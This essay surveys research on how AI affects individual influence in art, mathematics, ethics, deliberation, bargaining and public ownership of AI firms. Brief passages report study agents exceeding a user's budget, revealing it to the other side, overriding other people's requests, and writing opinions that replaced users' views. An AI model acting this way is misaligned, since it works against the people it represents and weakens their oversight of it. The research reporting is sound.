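In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet, such as Shakespeare or Emily Dickinson, and five by GPT-3.5 in that poet's style. Readers correctly judged whether a person or AI had written a poem 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the AI poems higher than the human ones for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Porter and Machery think readers liked the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. Most of the participants rarely read poetry, so poets might have judged differently.

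Results for pictures are similar. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, participants could not reliably tell AI images from human ones and liked the AI images more. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* reviews the research and reports that people often did no better than chance with the output of newer systems, even when they felt sure of their answers.

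Trained readers are harder to please. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading American writing programmes to write up to 450 words in the style of a prize-winning author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. AI models did the same task, first with only instructions and examples, then after extra training on everything the author had published. Readers compared one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which, and picked the one they thought was better. The table shows how often they picked the AI excerpt. The figures for models without the extra training are calculated from the odds reported in the paper.

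| | Better writing, trained writers | Better writing, general readers | Closer to the author's style, trained writers | Closer to the author's style, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with instructions only | 27% | 57% | 29% | 51% |
| AI trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

The extra training removed many of the clichés that had put trained writers off. The training and enough raw text to fill a novel cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3 percent of what the human writers would have charged for a manuscript of that length. This excludes the cost of turning the text into a coherent book.

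The models in this experiment date from 2024, so the human writers would probably do worse against today's. But the experiment tested only imitation, so neither the people nor the models had a chance to write in a way that nobody has before, which is how authors usually become influential. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite research in which writers who relied on AI produced less varied work. That might help somebody who writes differently to stand out.

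General readers hardly agreed about which excerpts were better. If tastes vary that much, no single style is likely to satisfy everybody, which leaves room for many kinds of writer. But an AI that can learn a new style for $81 could meet much of the demand for different styles.

### When people know that AI made it

People rate the same work lower if they think a machine made it. Porter and Machery told some readers that AI had written all the poems, told others that people had, and told the rest nothing. Those who believed AI had written the poems rated them lower, whether or not it had. In the picture study, the people who preferred AI images also gave lower ratings to images they suspected AI had made.

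People may avoid AI art less than their stated opinions suggest. In *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (2025), Martin Abel and Reed Johnson had more than 650 people read the first half of a story by ChatGPT. Half of them thought a human had written it. Those who knew the truth found the story more predictable and less authentic, but they were willing to give up as much pay and time as the others to find out how it ended.

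Figures from streaming services look better for human musicians. The French service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it received about 50,000 AI-generated tracks a day, 34 percent of all new tracks, but they made up only about 0.5 percent of plays. Up to 70 percent of those plays were fraudulent, mostly from bots used to collect royalties. This is decent evidence that a large supply of cheap music doesn't create an audience for it. It doesn't show that listeners rejected the music because a machine made it, since most plays go to older songs and most new human tracks also get almost no plays.

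Audiences must also be able to identify human work, or their preference for it won't protect people. In the fiction experiment, one of the best AI detectors identified 97 percent of the excerpts from ordinary models but only 3 percent of those from models with the extra training. If detectors fail, readers who want human novels would have to trust the publisher or meet the author.

### Why one song becomes a hit

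Even among human works, quality only partly explains success. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) by running the same music market several times. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands, and 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, listened to the songs and downloaded any they liked.

Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, and the researchers used their choices to measure each song's quality. The researchers split the other participants at random into eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world. If quality alone determined success, the same songs should have been downloaded most in all eight.

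The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th out of 48 songs for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. In every world where listeners saw download counts, popular songs were also further ahead of unpopular ones than in the group without counts. When the researchers ran the experiment again with the songs listed in order of popularity, success became even more unequal and even harder to predict.

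This happens because early luck accumulates. If the first few visitors happen to download a song, later visitors are more likely to try it, and some of them download it too. Salganik and colleagues think these effects are stronger outside the laboratory, where there is advertising, people talk to each other, and there are far more than 48 songs.

A flood of AI work would therefore make it harder for a person to be noticed, even if the AI work were no better. Suppose a million people each read ten articles a week. If a thousand new articles come out, each gets 10,000 readers on average. If AI raises the number of new articles to a million, the average falls to ten, and most get fewer because a few hits take a large share of the readers. A nurse's article about night staffing might be as good as before but never get the first few readers it needs. Musicians and writers who were already famous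 would have a large advantage.

The experiment also suggests that whoever designs the list has some power over what succeeds. *Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, inverted the ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered. The owner of a music service could therefore make a hit out of a mediocre song but would struggle to keep an outstanding one from succeeding. That is encouraging for people who make outstanding work, though once AI does most things better, most outstanding work might be AI's.

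AI could also reduce the role of luck. An assistant that reads everything published about hospitals could find the nurse's article without relying on download counts, and show it to the member of parliament drafting a law on staffing. This could be better than the present system for unknown writers. It would also give the company behind the assistant much more control over what people read than anyone has had through a chart of popular songs.

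### Moral advice and philosophy

In the first tests of AI in ethics, ordinary people judged the AI. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong, without saying which were by people and which by GPT-4. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness.

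The human writers in that study were not experts. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues, compared GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

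This matters for advice columnists but shows little about philosophy. Appiah's readers want sensible answers to everyday problems, whereas the most influential philosophers often said things that sounded wrong at first. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham argued that animals matter morally because they can suffer. A panel of his contemporaries would probably have rated this argument poorly, and an AI trained to please such a panel would probably not have made it.

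Philosophy also has no equivalent of a computer-checked proof. If an AI produced a new theory of justice, philosophers could argue for decades without settling whether it was right. This is partly why Laine thought intellectuals would keep their influence longer than scientists. When experts disagree about which arguments are good, an argument's influence depends heavily on who adopts and teaches it, and people still do most of that.

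AI could change this even if it never persuades philosophers. Millions of people already ask chatbots for advice, so a chatbot's answer about when it is acceptable to break a promise may reach more people in a week than a philosopher reaches in a lifetime, and most of them will never compare that answer with Appiah's.

### Mathematics, where AI is furthest ahead

AI already does much of the most admired work in mathematics better than mathematicians can. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of results from AI, which is more than were solved between 1992 and 2025. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

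Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples, which are single cases that show a general claim to be false, made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's over the past decade. This counts against some mathematicians' earlier suspicion that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

AI has also made such results cheap. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases, and estimates that each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

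Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already objected to this use of AI in September, in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but say solving problems is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding. A solution normally contains a new idea. Other mathematicians give talks about the idea and simplify it until it fits into a textbook, and decades later engineers may use it without knowing where it came from. The medallists argue that ideas from AI will never become "fully alive" unless people are willing to explain and simplify them.

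If they are right, mathematicians keep considerable influence, because they decide which of AI's ideas everybody else learns. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is sure that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 papers, they could use them to do new things, some of them practical. He adds that this is a reason to keep human understanding central only if one doesn't want to hand the understanding over to AI as well.

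This last condition is the weak point in the medallists' case. The mathematician Levent Doğan agrees with them about understanding, but asks why anyone should assume that AI's ability stops at proving theorems. An AI that can find a proof can probably also learn to simplify it and write the textbook. His reply is one of the *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI. In the other, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always used theorems they hadn't fully understood. He compares solving famous problems to finding a ship's longitude, a once-celebrated skill that any phone can now do.

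Automating mathematics could take more from people than automating the calculation of longitude did. A navigator's skill only served to find the ship's position, whereas mathematicians also decide where their subject goes next. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems itself and published its prompts for only ten of the results, so other mathematicians had little say in the choice and could learn little about how to do the same. However, if companies sell access to models this good, a schoolteacher with an interesting question could settle it for a few hundred dollars, which was practically impossible before.

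AI can also put a person's idea to wider use, as Roman Sauer's experience shows. His favourite technique replaces one kind of geometric object with another borrowed from a distant branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that he was stunned to find the technique, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common. A human reader might have needed years to see that it applied to either problem.

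People can keep this kind of influence only if some of them continue to have ideas that AI hasn't had. Students normally learn to do this by working on modest problems their supervisors suggest, and AI can now solve many of those first. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports the fear that without a change there will be "no more math in 50 years". If young people stop training, Sauer's generation could be the last to supply AI with techniques.

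### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians are using AI heavily while they argue about what it means. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read all 152 new papers in two fields from one week in September. Authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself in 53 papers (35 percent) and using no AI in only 4 percent. More than half of the papers had no statement about AI use. Mathematical use was reported in most of the 67 that had one, but people who used AI may be more likely to mention it. The number of new papers has doubled in some areas in less than a year, according to *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), so mathematicians, like musicians, now face a flood of new work.

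The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, says every result should have specific authors who take credit for it and answer for its correctness. It warns that AI models often fail to cite the human work they draw on. Most publishers also refuse to list AI as an author because a program can't take responsibility.

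AI companies have set their own rules for authorship. In May, an OpenAI model settled a famous problem about distances between points, and the paper's only author was "OpenAI". In *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow says an OpenAI researcher asked him and his co-blogger not to single out the people who had prompted the model and checked its proof, because the whole company had achieved it. Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Some mathematicians declined to sign the Leiden Declaration because they also want to credit an AI that finds a valid proof. Michael Harris replies in *Quick clarification on authorship* that the declaration's insistence on human authors is a political position and was never meant as a logical deduction.

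Harris is right to call it political, because credit is how mathematicians gain influence over one another. A young researcher who proves something important gets a job, students and invitations to speak, and so a say in what others work on. If the credit goes to a company, the company gains that influence, and its employees are easier to replace than a professor with tenure. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, takes the opposite view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He admits he fears for his job, but argues that the aim should be to add to public knowledge, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries.

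Juhász's position is hard to fault as a view of what mathematics is for, since a patient who recovers because of a theorem doesn't care who proved it. But it leaves open the possibility that mathematicians will have no more effect on their subject than anyone else, which is the loss that worries people who ask what influence individuals would keep.

### What chess players kept

Optimists often point to chess. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat anybody. Yet chess is popular, and Magnus Carlsen is far more famous than any program. People want to watch somebody who can be nervous, make mistakes and lose. The same should be true of singers and novelists. The analyst Ben Thompson expects people to keep paying for things other people make.

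Human chess has a real audience, but Carlsen's fame is not the same as influence over chess ideas. Leading players now prepare their openings with computers, and when a program plays a strange move successfully, people copy it. AI has had a similar influence on Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950. The quality of their decisions had barely changed for decades, then rose sharply after AI began beating the best players. The professionals weren't only repeating what AI had shown them, since they also tried more new moves than before, but AI had started the change.

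Chess players who can't contribute new ideas can still compete against each other. Mathematicians don't have this protection, as djbinder points out, because their subject is cumulative and a theorem needs proving only once. Philosophy and politics are closer to mathematics than to chess in this respect. If people read a philosopher only because they enjoy watching a human think, she could be as famous as the chess player Magnus Carlsen while everyone took their views on justice from AI.

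Sauer's technique helped to solve two hard problems, but hardly anyone outside mathematics has heard of him. An economy that pays for human performers would benefit people like Carlsen but might do nothing for people like Sauer.

Fame can still lead to influence. A singer with fifty million fans can raise money for a strike or tell her fans how to vote, and they may listen because they feel they know her. But very few people can become that famous, and the music market suggests that luck would play a large part in who did. Politicians and AI owners would also have good reason to court them.

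An ordinary person's best protection is probably that some works matter because of who wrote them. Anne Frank's diary would have had little effect if a machine had made it up, however well it was written. The member of parliament quoted the nurse's article because she had been on the ward at three in the morning and could say what happened. An AI could describe the same night in better prose, but its account would have no authority unless the AI had been there too.

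This protection is weaker than it sounds, because AI can also produce thousands of convincing articles by invented nurses. A real nurse would need to prove who she was, perhaps through her union or a newspaper that had checked her identity. She would also need to keep seeing things that other people don't. If machines take over the night shift, their logs will record what happens on the ward, and the hospital's owner will decide who may read them.

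## Experiments on ordinary people using AI to deliberate and bargain

A nurse could have her own AI system, just as the hospital's owner would. It could work out her legal right to see the ward's logs, find every other nurse with the same complaint, draft their case and negotiate for them. Today she would need a lawyer, a researcher, an organiser and a negotiator, and she could not afford any of them. This is the best reason to think that AI might give ordinary people more influence than they have now.

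### How cheap bargaining could help scattered groups

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the fullest version of this argument. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could strike a deal that left both better off. Real groups rarely manage this, because finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them usually costs more than the deal is worth.

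Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose AI agents (systems that act for them with little supervision) learn that a factory wants to pollute more and instantly form a bargaining group. Suppose the extra pollution would earn the factory £2 million and do £300 of harm to each resident. The total harm is £3 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over £300, so today the factory would probably go ahead. If agents could organise everyone for £1 each, the residents could jointly demand £3 million, and the factory would drop its plan.

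This works only if the residents have a legal right to refuse. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents would have to pay it at least £2 million to stop, or £200 each, which someone without an income might not have. Krier accepts that the starting rights affect who ends up richer, and leaves the choice of those rights to democratic politics.

Governments are interested in the idea too. In a document for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) describes a future in which AI agents are people's "faithful representatives" and can cheaply mobilise and negotiate for them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that such agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users.

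### An AI mediator

Before a group can make a demand, its members have to agree on one. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested whether AI could help people agree. They built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and ran experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five.

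Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. The members ranked them and criticised the winner, which the system then revised.

To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers randomly chose one person in each of 75 groups to act as mediator, trained them and offered them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Professional mediators might have done better.

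Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. The gap grew by about eight percentage points after AI mediation, but did not change when people only read one another's opinions. People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, but their views had a weight of 36 percent in the revised statements, so the system did not simply side with the majority.

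*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that building a system to maximise consensus may conflict with the autonomy deliberation is supposed to express. For example, a nurse who wants to break up the AI companies might find that the AI mediator had softened her demand until everybody could accept it.

### From statements to decisions

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. After the discussions, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent. The assembly was a research exercise, and its conclusions were not binding. A later review, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), still describes a gap between what such systems can do and their use in public decisions.

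A separate platform, developed at Stanford, has been piloted with the government of Washington, DC. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) quotes a coordinator who called the platform "very much in the building stage" and hoped later discussions would cover real policy issues, so that more seemed to be at stake.

Governments are often free to ignore assemblies that have no AI mediator, too. When randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, in the United States, drew up guidelines for local government's use of AI, the county council kept the final say, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* attributes the frequent disconnection between public participation and policy partly to a lack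 of political will, which AI doesn't supply. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expects AI to make good discussion possible among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens. But a government can still ignore what the larger group says unless its members can vote that government out.

### When one side has better AI

If people send AI to bargain for them, the result may depend on whose AI is better. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate simulated sales of real cars, electronics and homes. Compared with deals between two copies of a strong model, buyers with a weaker model paid 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers with a weaker model received 7 to 14 percent less. One weak model exceeded its buyer's budget about 12 percent of the time, and some weak models told the seller the budget when asked, then paid more than the list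 price.

These deals had no real users, so they couldn't show whether the losers would notice, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) could. For a week in December 2025, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. In two of the market's four runs, the company randomly assigned each person either its strongest model at the time or its smallest.

For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. It sold one broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same person for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

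People represented by the weaker model did not notice that they were getting worse deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 on average and the weaker model's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's staff are an unusual group, but they probably know more about AI than most people, so there is little reason to expect the public to do better.

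This undermines one of Krier's main safeguards. He expects competition to protect people because they can quickly identify and abandon an agent that serves them badly, but people won't leave a bad agent if they think it is doing well. Independent testers could compare agents, but they would have to test actual bargaining, because general ability is a poor guide to it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from three companies. Among models from the same company, the more capable one took a larger share of the gains. This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's best model, though highly capable, was the weakest seller of the three leading models.

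A minimum standard for AI agents would still prevent some of the worst losses. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 percent of negotiations, while the most capable group never did. Krier suggests that governments or charities could pay for basic agents, as they do for public defenders, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than yours. But phones don't compete with each other, as negotiating agents do. Public defenders are a closer comparison, and rich defendants still hire their own lawyers.

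### A tenant and a landlord

Suppose a landlord would accept £900 a month for a flat and a tenant would pay up to £1,100. If both have equally good AI and split the difference, the rent is £1,000.

The landlord may have a better model than the tenant. In Liang and Xu's experiments, swapping which side had the stronger of two models from the same company moved about 17 percent of the gains from one side to the other. If half of that shift is the effect of going from equal models to unequal ones, the landlord gains another 8.5 percent of the £200 gap, or £17 a month. The 2 percent that Zhu and colleagues found would be £20 a month. The tenant would lose between £200 and £240 a year and probably never find out.

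Other changes could matter much more.

| Situation | Landlord's minimum | Tenant's maximum | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal AI | £900 | £1,100 | £1,000 |
| Landlord has better AI | £900 | £1,100 | £1,017 |
| Equal AI, and another applicant offers £1,080 | £1,080 | £1,100 | £1,090 |
| Equal AI, and forty tenants bargain together | £800 | £1,100 | £950 |
| Equal AI, and the tenant has lost her wages | £900 | £600 | No deal |

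The fourth row shows the strongest case for Krier's argument. A landlord can easily replace one tenant, but if forty threaten to leave at once, he faces months of empty flats and might accept £800. Organising saves each tenant £50 a month, about three times what she would lose because the landlord has better AI. But landlords could also act together. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Agentic Inequality* that pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high without any explicit agreement. They also point out that richer users can run more agents, as well as better ones.

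In the last row, even the best AI in the world could find no rent that both the tenant and the landlord would accept. If AI replaced human labour, most people would be in the tenant's position unless they had some other income.

People would need something else to bargain with, such as their votes or a town's right to refuse a data centre. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and artists negotiate together over the use of their work to build AI. Negotiating together would give them more leverage, because an AI company would hardly miss one writer's work but might miss a whole profession's. This leverage would last only as long as AI companies needed new information from people.

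### When everyone has their own agent

A tenants' group has to stay united, and personal agents have so far been bad at this. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each person had a separate agent with a single agent that served everybody. It used 77 scenarios in which several people's requests competed for something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's appointments or the money for a group meal.

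The teams usually did worse than a single agent, and did so on average in all four types of setting. With the shared computing budget, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, even though the agents could message one another, while a single agent achieved 64 percent. In the group orders and bookings, at least one agent overrode another person's request in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the trials.

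Agents in larger teams were also less likely to act. With one model, the share of agents that took any action on the shared budget fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Krier's coalition is much larger than these teams, with 10,000 members.

One cause may be that copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), giving each of nine agents a different number helped copies of one model spread out, and they completed an average of 7.3 out of eight jobs, up from 5.0. Another model made the same choice whatever number it had.

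Some of these failures are easy to fix. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the teams' success rate with Opus 5 from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent. With the computing budget, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent once they had a leader who was told to put the most valuable work first. But Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents that meet by chance in a shared system may have no leader.

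This suggests that forty tenants would do better with agreed rules or a joint representative than with forty separate advocates. Unions and political parties already work this way, and their leaders decide how much each member's interests count. AI wouldn't remove this problem, because whoever runs the joint agent would make the same decision.

### Is it still your influence?

Personal AI would help most when it is about as good as the other side's, when its user still has something the other side wants, and when it is loyal to her instead of to the company that provides it. Loyalty may be the hardest to secure, because a few companies own most of the best models. *The Coasean Singularity?* argues that much depends on whether agents work within one platform or across several. An agent supplied by a lettings website might show the tenant only the flats that earn the website a commission. Krier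 would let providers refuse topics they consider harmful to their brand, and a tax on AI could be one of those topics.

Even when an agent is loyal, it can be unclear whether the influence belongs to the agent or to the person it represents. People already act through lawyers, union officials and members of parliament, and we say that a woman who wins a case through her lawyer has won it. That seems right as long as the lawyer would have argued for something else if she had wanted it, and she could have found out what the lawyer was doing and stopped it.

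*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI representatives meet this standard. It presents a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users, using the Habermas Machine's voting method. Each agent interviews its user, then joins debates while the user is away, writes opinions in the user's name and ranks possible group statements.

The opinions that agents wrote on their own were noticeably more alike than those written after users were interviewed about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that knew more about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual views. Still, it suggests that the model's tendencies were replacing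 some of the users' views in the opinions agents wrote on their own.

Users could correct anything their agent had written, and the website sent weekly emails encouraging them to do so. Only 8 of the 91 users who submitted an opinion through one of the website's own agents ever revised one. Some of the others may have been happy with what their agent wrote, but many probably never read it.

An agent can also know a person's tastes and still misjudge what he wants. In Anthropic's market, one employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. He could see the mistake as soon as he collected the board, but if an agent misrepresented his opinion in a policy debate, he could miss it much more easily.

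Deliberation is also supposed to change people's minds. If a nurse's agent hears the other side's arguments for her, she has no chance to be persuaded by them or to think of a better reply. Low and colleagues leave open whether reading the final statement could make up for this.

Suppose a nurse decides to fight for safer night shifts, tells her AI agent to make the case, and checks what it wrote. She has used her own influence, even if the agent did nearly all the work. If the agent instead picks the causes and writes the opinions without her attention, much of the influence belongs to whoever trained the model. A million such agents would look like mass participation, but a government that listened to them might mostly be responding to the output of one company's model.

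## Proposals to spread ownership, and the record of existing public funds

If a nurse owned part of the company that built her AI agent, she would receive some of its profits and might have a say in how the agent treats her. Politicians, economists and AI companies have proposed several ways to give citizens such a stake. Most of these proposals would pay citizens but give them little control.

### Who would control the capital

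Trammell and Ho sort the proposals by how much control citizens would have over the capital that earns the income.

| Proposal | How people get the money | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Owners choose to give it | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | The government pays everyone cash | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state owns shares and spends or hands out the returns | Their votes for the politicians who also act as shareholders |
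| Universal basic capital | Everyone gets shares of their own | Shareholder votes, with no state in between |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Everyone gets machines they can turn off | The machines themselves |

The usual worry about a basic income is that it lasts only while the state keeps paying and companies keep obeying the state. If the payments stopped, people without jobs could not strike to get them back. Shares are a little safer, because a shareholder is still entitled to dividends if the company moves abroad, where a tax might not reach it. Trammell and Ho suspect the worry about basic income is too fatalistic, since rich countries already support millions of people who don't work.

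They also warn that their ranking is rough. A public fund that voted its shares aggressively might give citizens more influence over a company than they would have as millions of small shareholders who never voted.

A government could also hand out cash and let people buy shares if they wanted control. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might not. People used to living on wages might save too little, and one big fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals. Widespread ownership also protects people who own nothing, by making it harder for the very rich to dominate everyone. A nurse who sells her shares to a billionaire keeps the whole price, but the billionaire's extra power harms everyone.

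When Russia began privatising state companies in 1992, the government gave every citizen a voucher for shares in them. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply while inflation was destroying their savings. Within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry, partly through later deals with the government. A scheme meant to spread power would therefore probably have to stop people from selling their stakes.

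### Half of every large AI company

The most ambitious bill so far is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026. It would give a public fund half the stock of every company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, the chips inside them or advanced robots.

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to give the fund 100 new ones, halving everyone else's stake. The fund would get the same mix of share types as existing shareholders, including any with extra votes, so a founder with 52 percent of the votes would be left with 26 percent. The fund would have exactly half the votes, enough to block any decision that needs a majority but not enough to win a vote alone.

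Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate their AI operations from the rest, which is very little time to break up a company the size of Google.

Seven commissioners would cast the fund's votes and choose its representatives on company boards. Those representatives would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this cost the company money. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two houses of Congress. At most four could belong to the same party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. But the bill does not stagger their five-year terms, so one president would appoint all seven at the start.

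Sanders introduced the bill with no co-sponsors, and it went to the Senate's finance committee the same day, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Sanders could reintroduce it if Democrats win a majority, but President Trump could veto it. Mueller's *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026) reports that progressives are already discussing how to use government stakes in companies if they win in 2028.

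In a July 2026 survey, 69 percent of respondents supported a 50 percent transfer of stock. That support might fall if the companies that would lose half their stock advertised against the transfer.

### What half would pay

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office expects the fund to pay out 5 percent of its value each year, or more than $1,000 to each person in America. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million people.

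The source of the cash is less clear. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. To pay the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total, because the other shareholders would get the same amount. OpenAI still makes a loss, and many of its competitors spend heavily on data centres.

The table shows what each resident would receive if the companies paid out all their profits and Congress gave the public's half directly to residents. If the companies reinvested half their profits, the payments would be half as large.

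| Companies' combined yearly profit | The public's half | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $200 billion | $580 |
| $700 billion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $2,900 |
| $10 trillion | $5 trillion | $14,600 |

The first row uses the profits from Goldstein and Salib's scenario of fierce competition, where people gain mostly through low prices. Public ownership pays them less than most American nurses earn in a week. The last row assumes AI profits equal to about a third of current US GDP. A family of four would then receive about $58,000 a year, enough to live on in most of the country.

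A public stake works as a kind of insurance. It pays little if AI profits stay modest and a lot if most income goes to AI owners, which is when people would need the money.

### OpenAI's offer and the Trump administration

In 2025, Sam Altman suggested to the Trump administration that the government take a much smaller stake in OpenAI. He had in mind a mix of Alaska's oil fund and the government's new investment accounts for children, according to Semafor's *Inside Altman’s pitch on government AI stake*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the reported offer at 1 to 5 percent of OpenAI's stock. In April 2026, OpenAI published a version of the idea in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which describes its proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory".

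In July the talks were still very preliminary, and a deal would probably have needed an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). At a valuation of $850 billion, a 5 percent stake in OpenAI is worth about $124 per American, and a 5 percent yearly payout would give each person about $6 a year. OpenAI wanted other AI companies to donate similar stakes. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 percent, each person would get about $100 a year. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration. The small sums give some support to that view, though the stake could grow in value.

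Trump liked the idea of public stakes. In June he told reporters that he might discuss it with all the big AI companies and that Americans would like AI better if they benefited from it. But no legal mechanism for such a plan existed at the time (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, called Sanders's version a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

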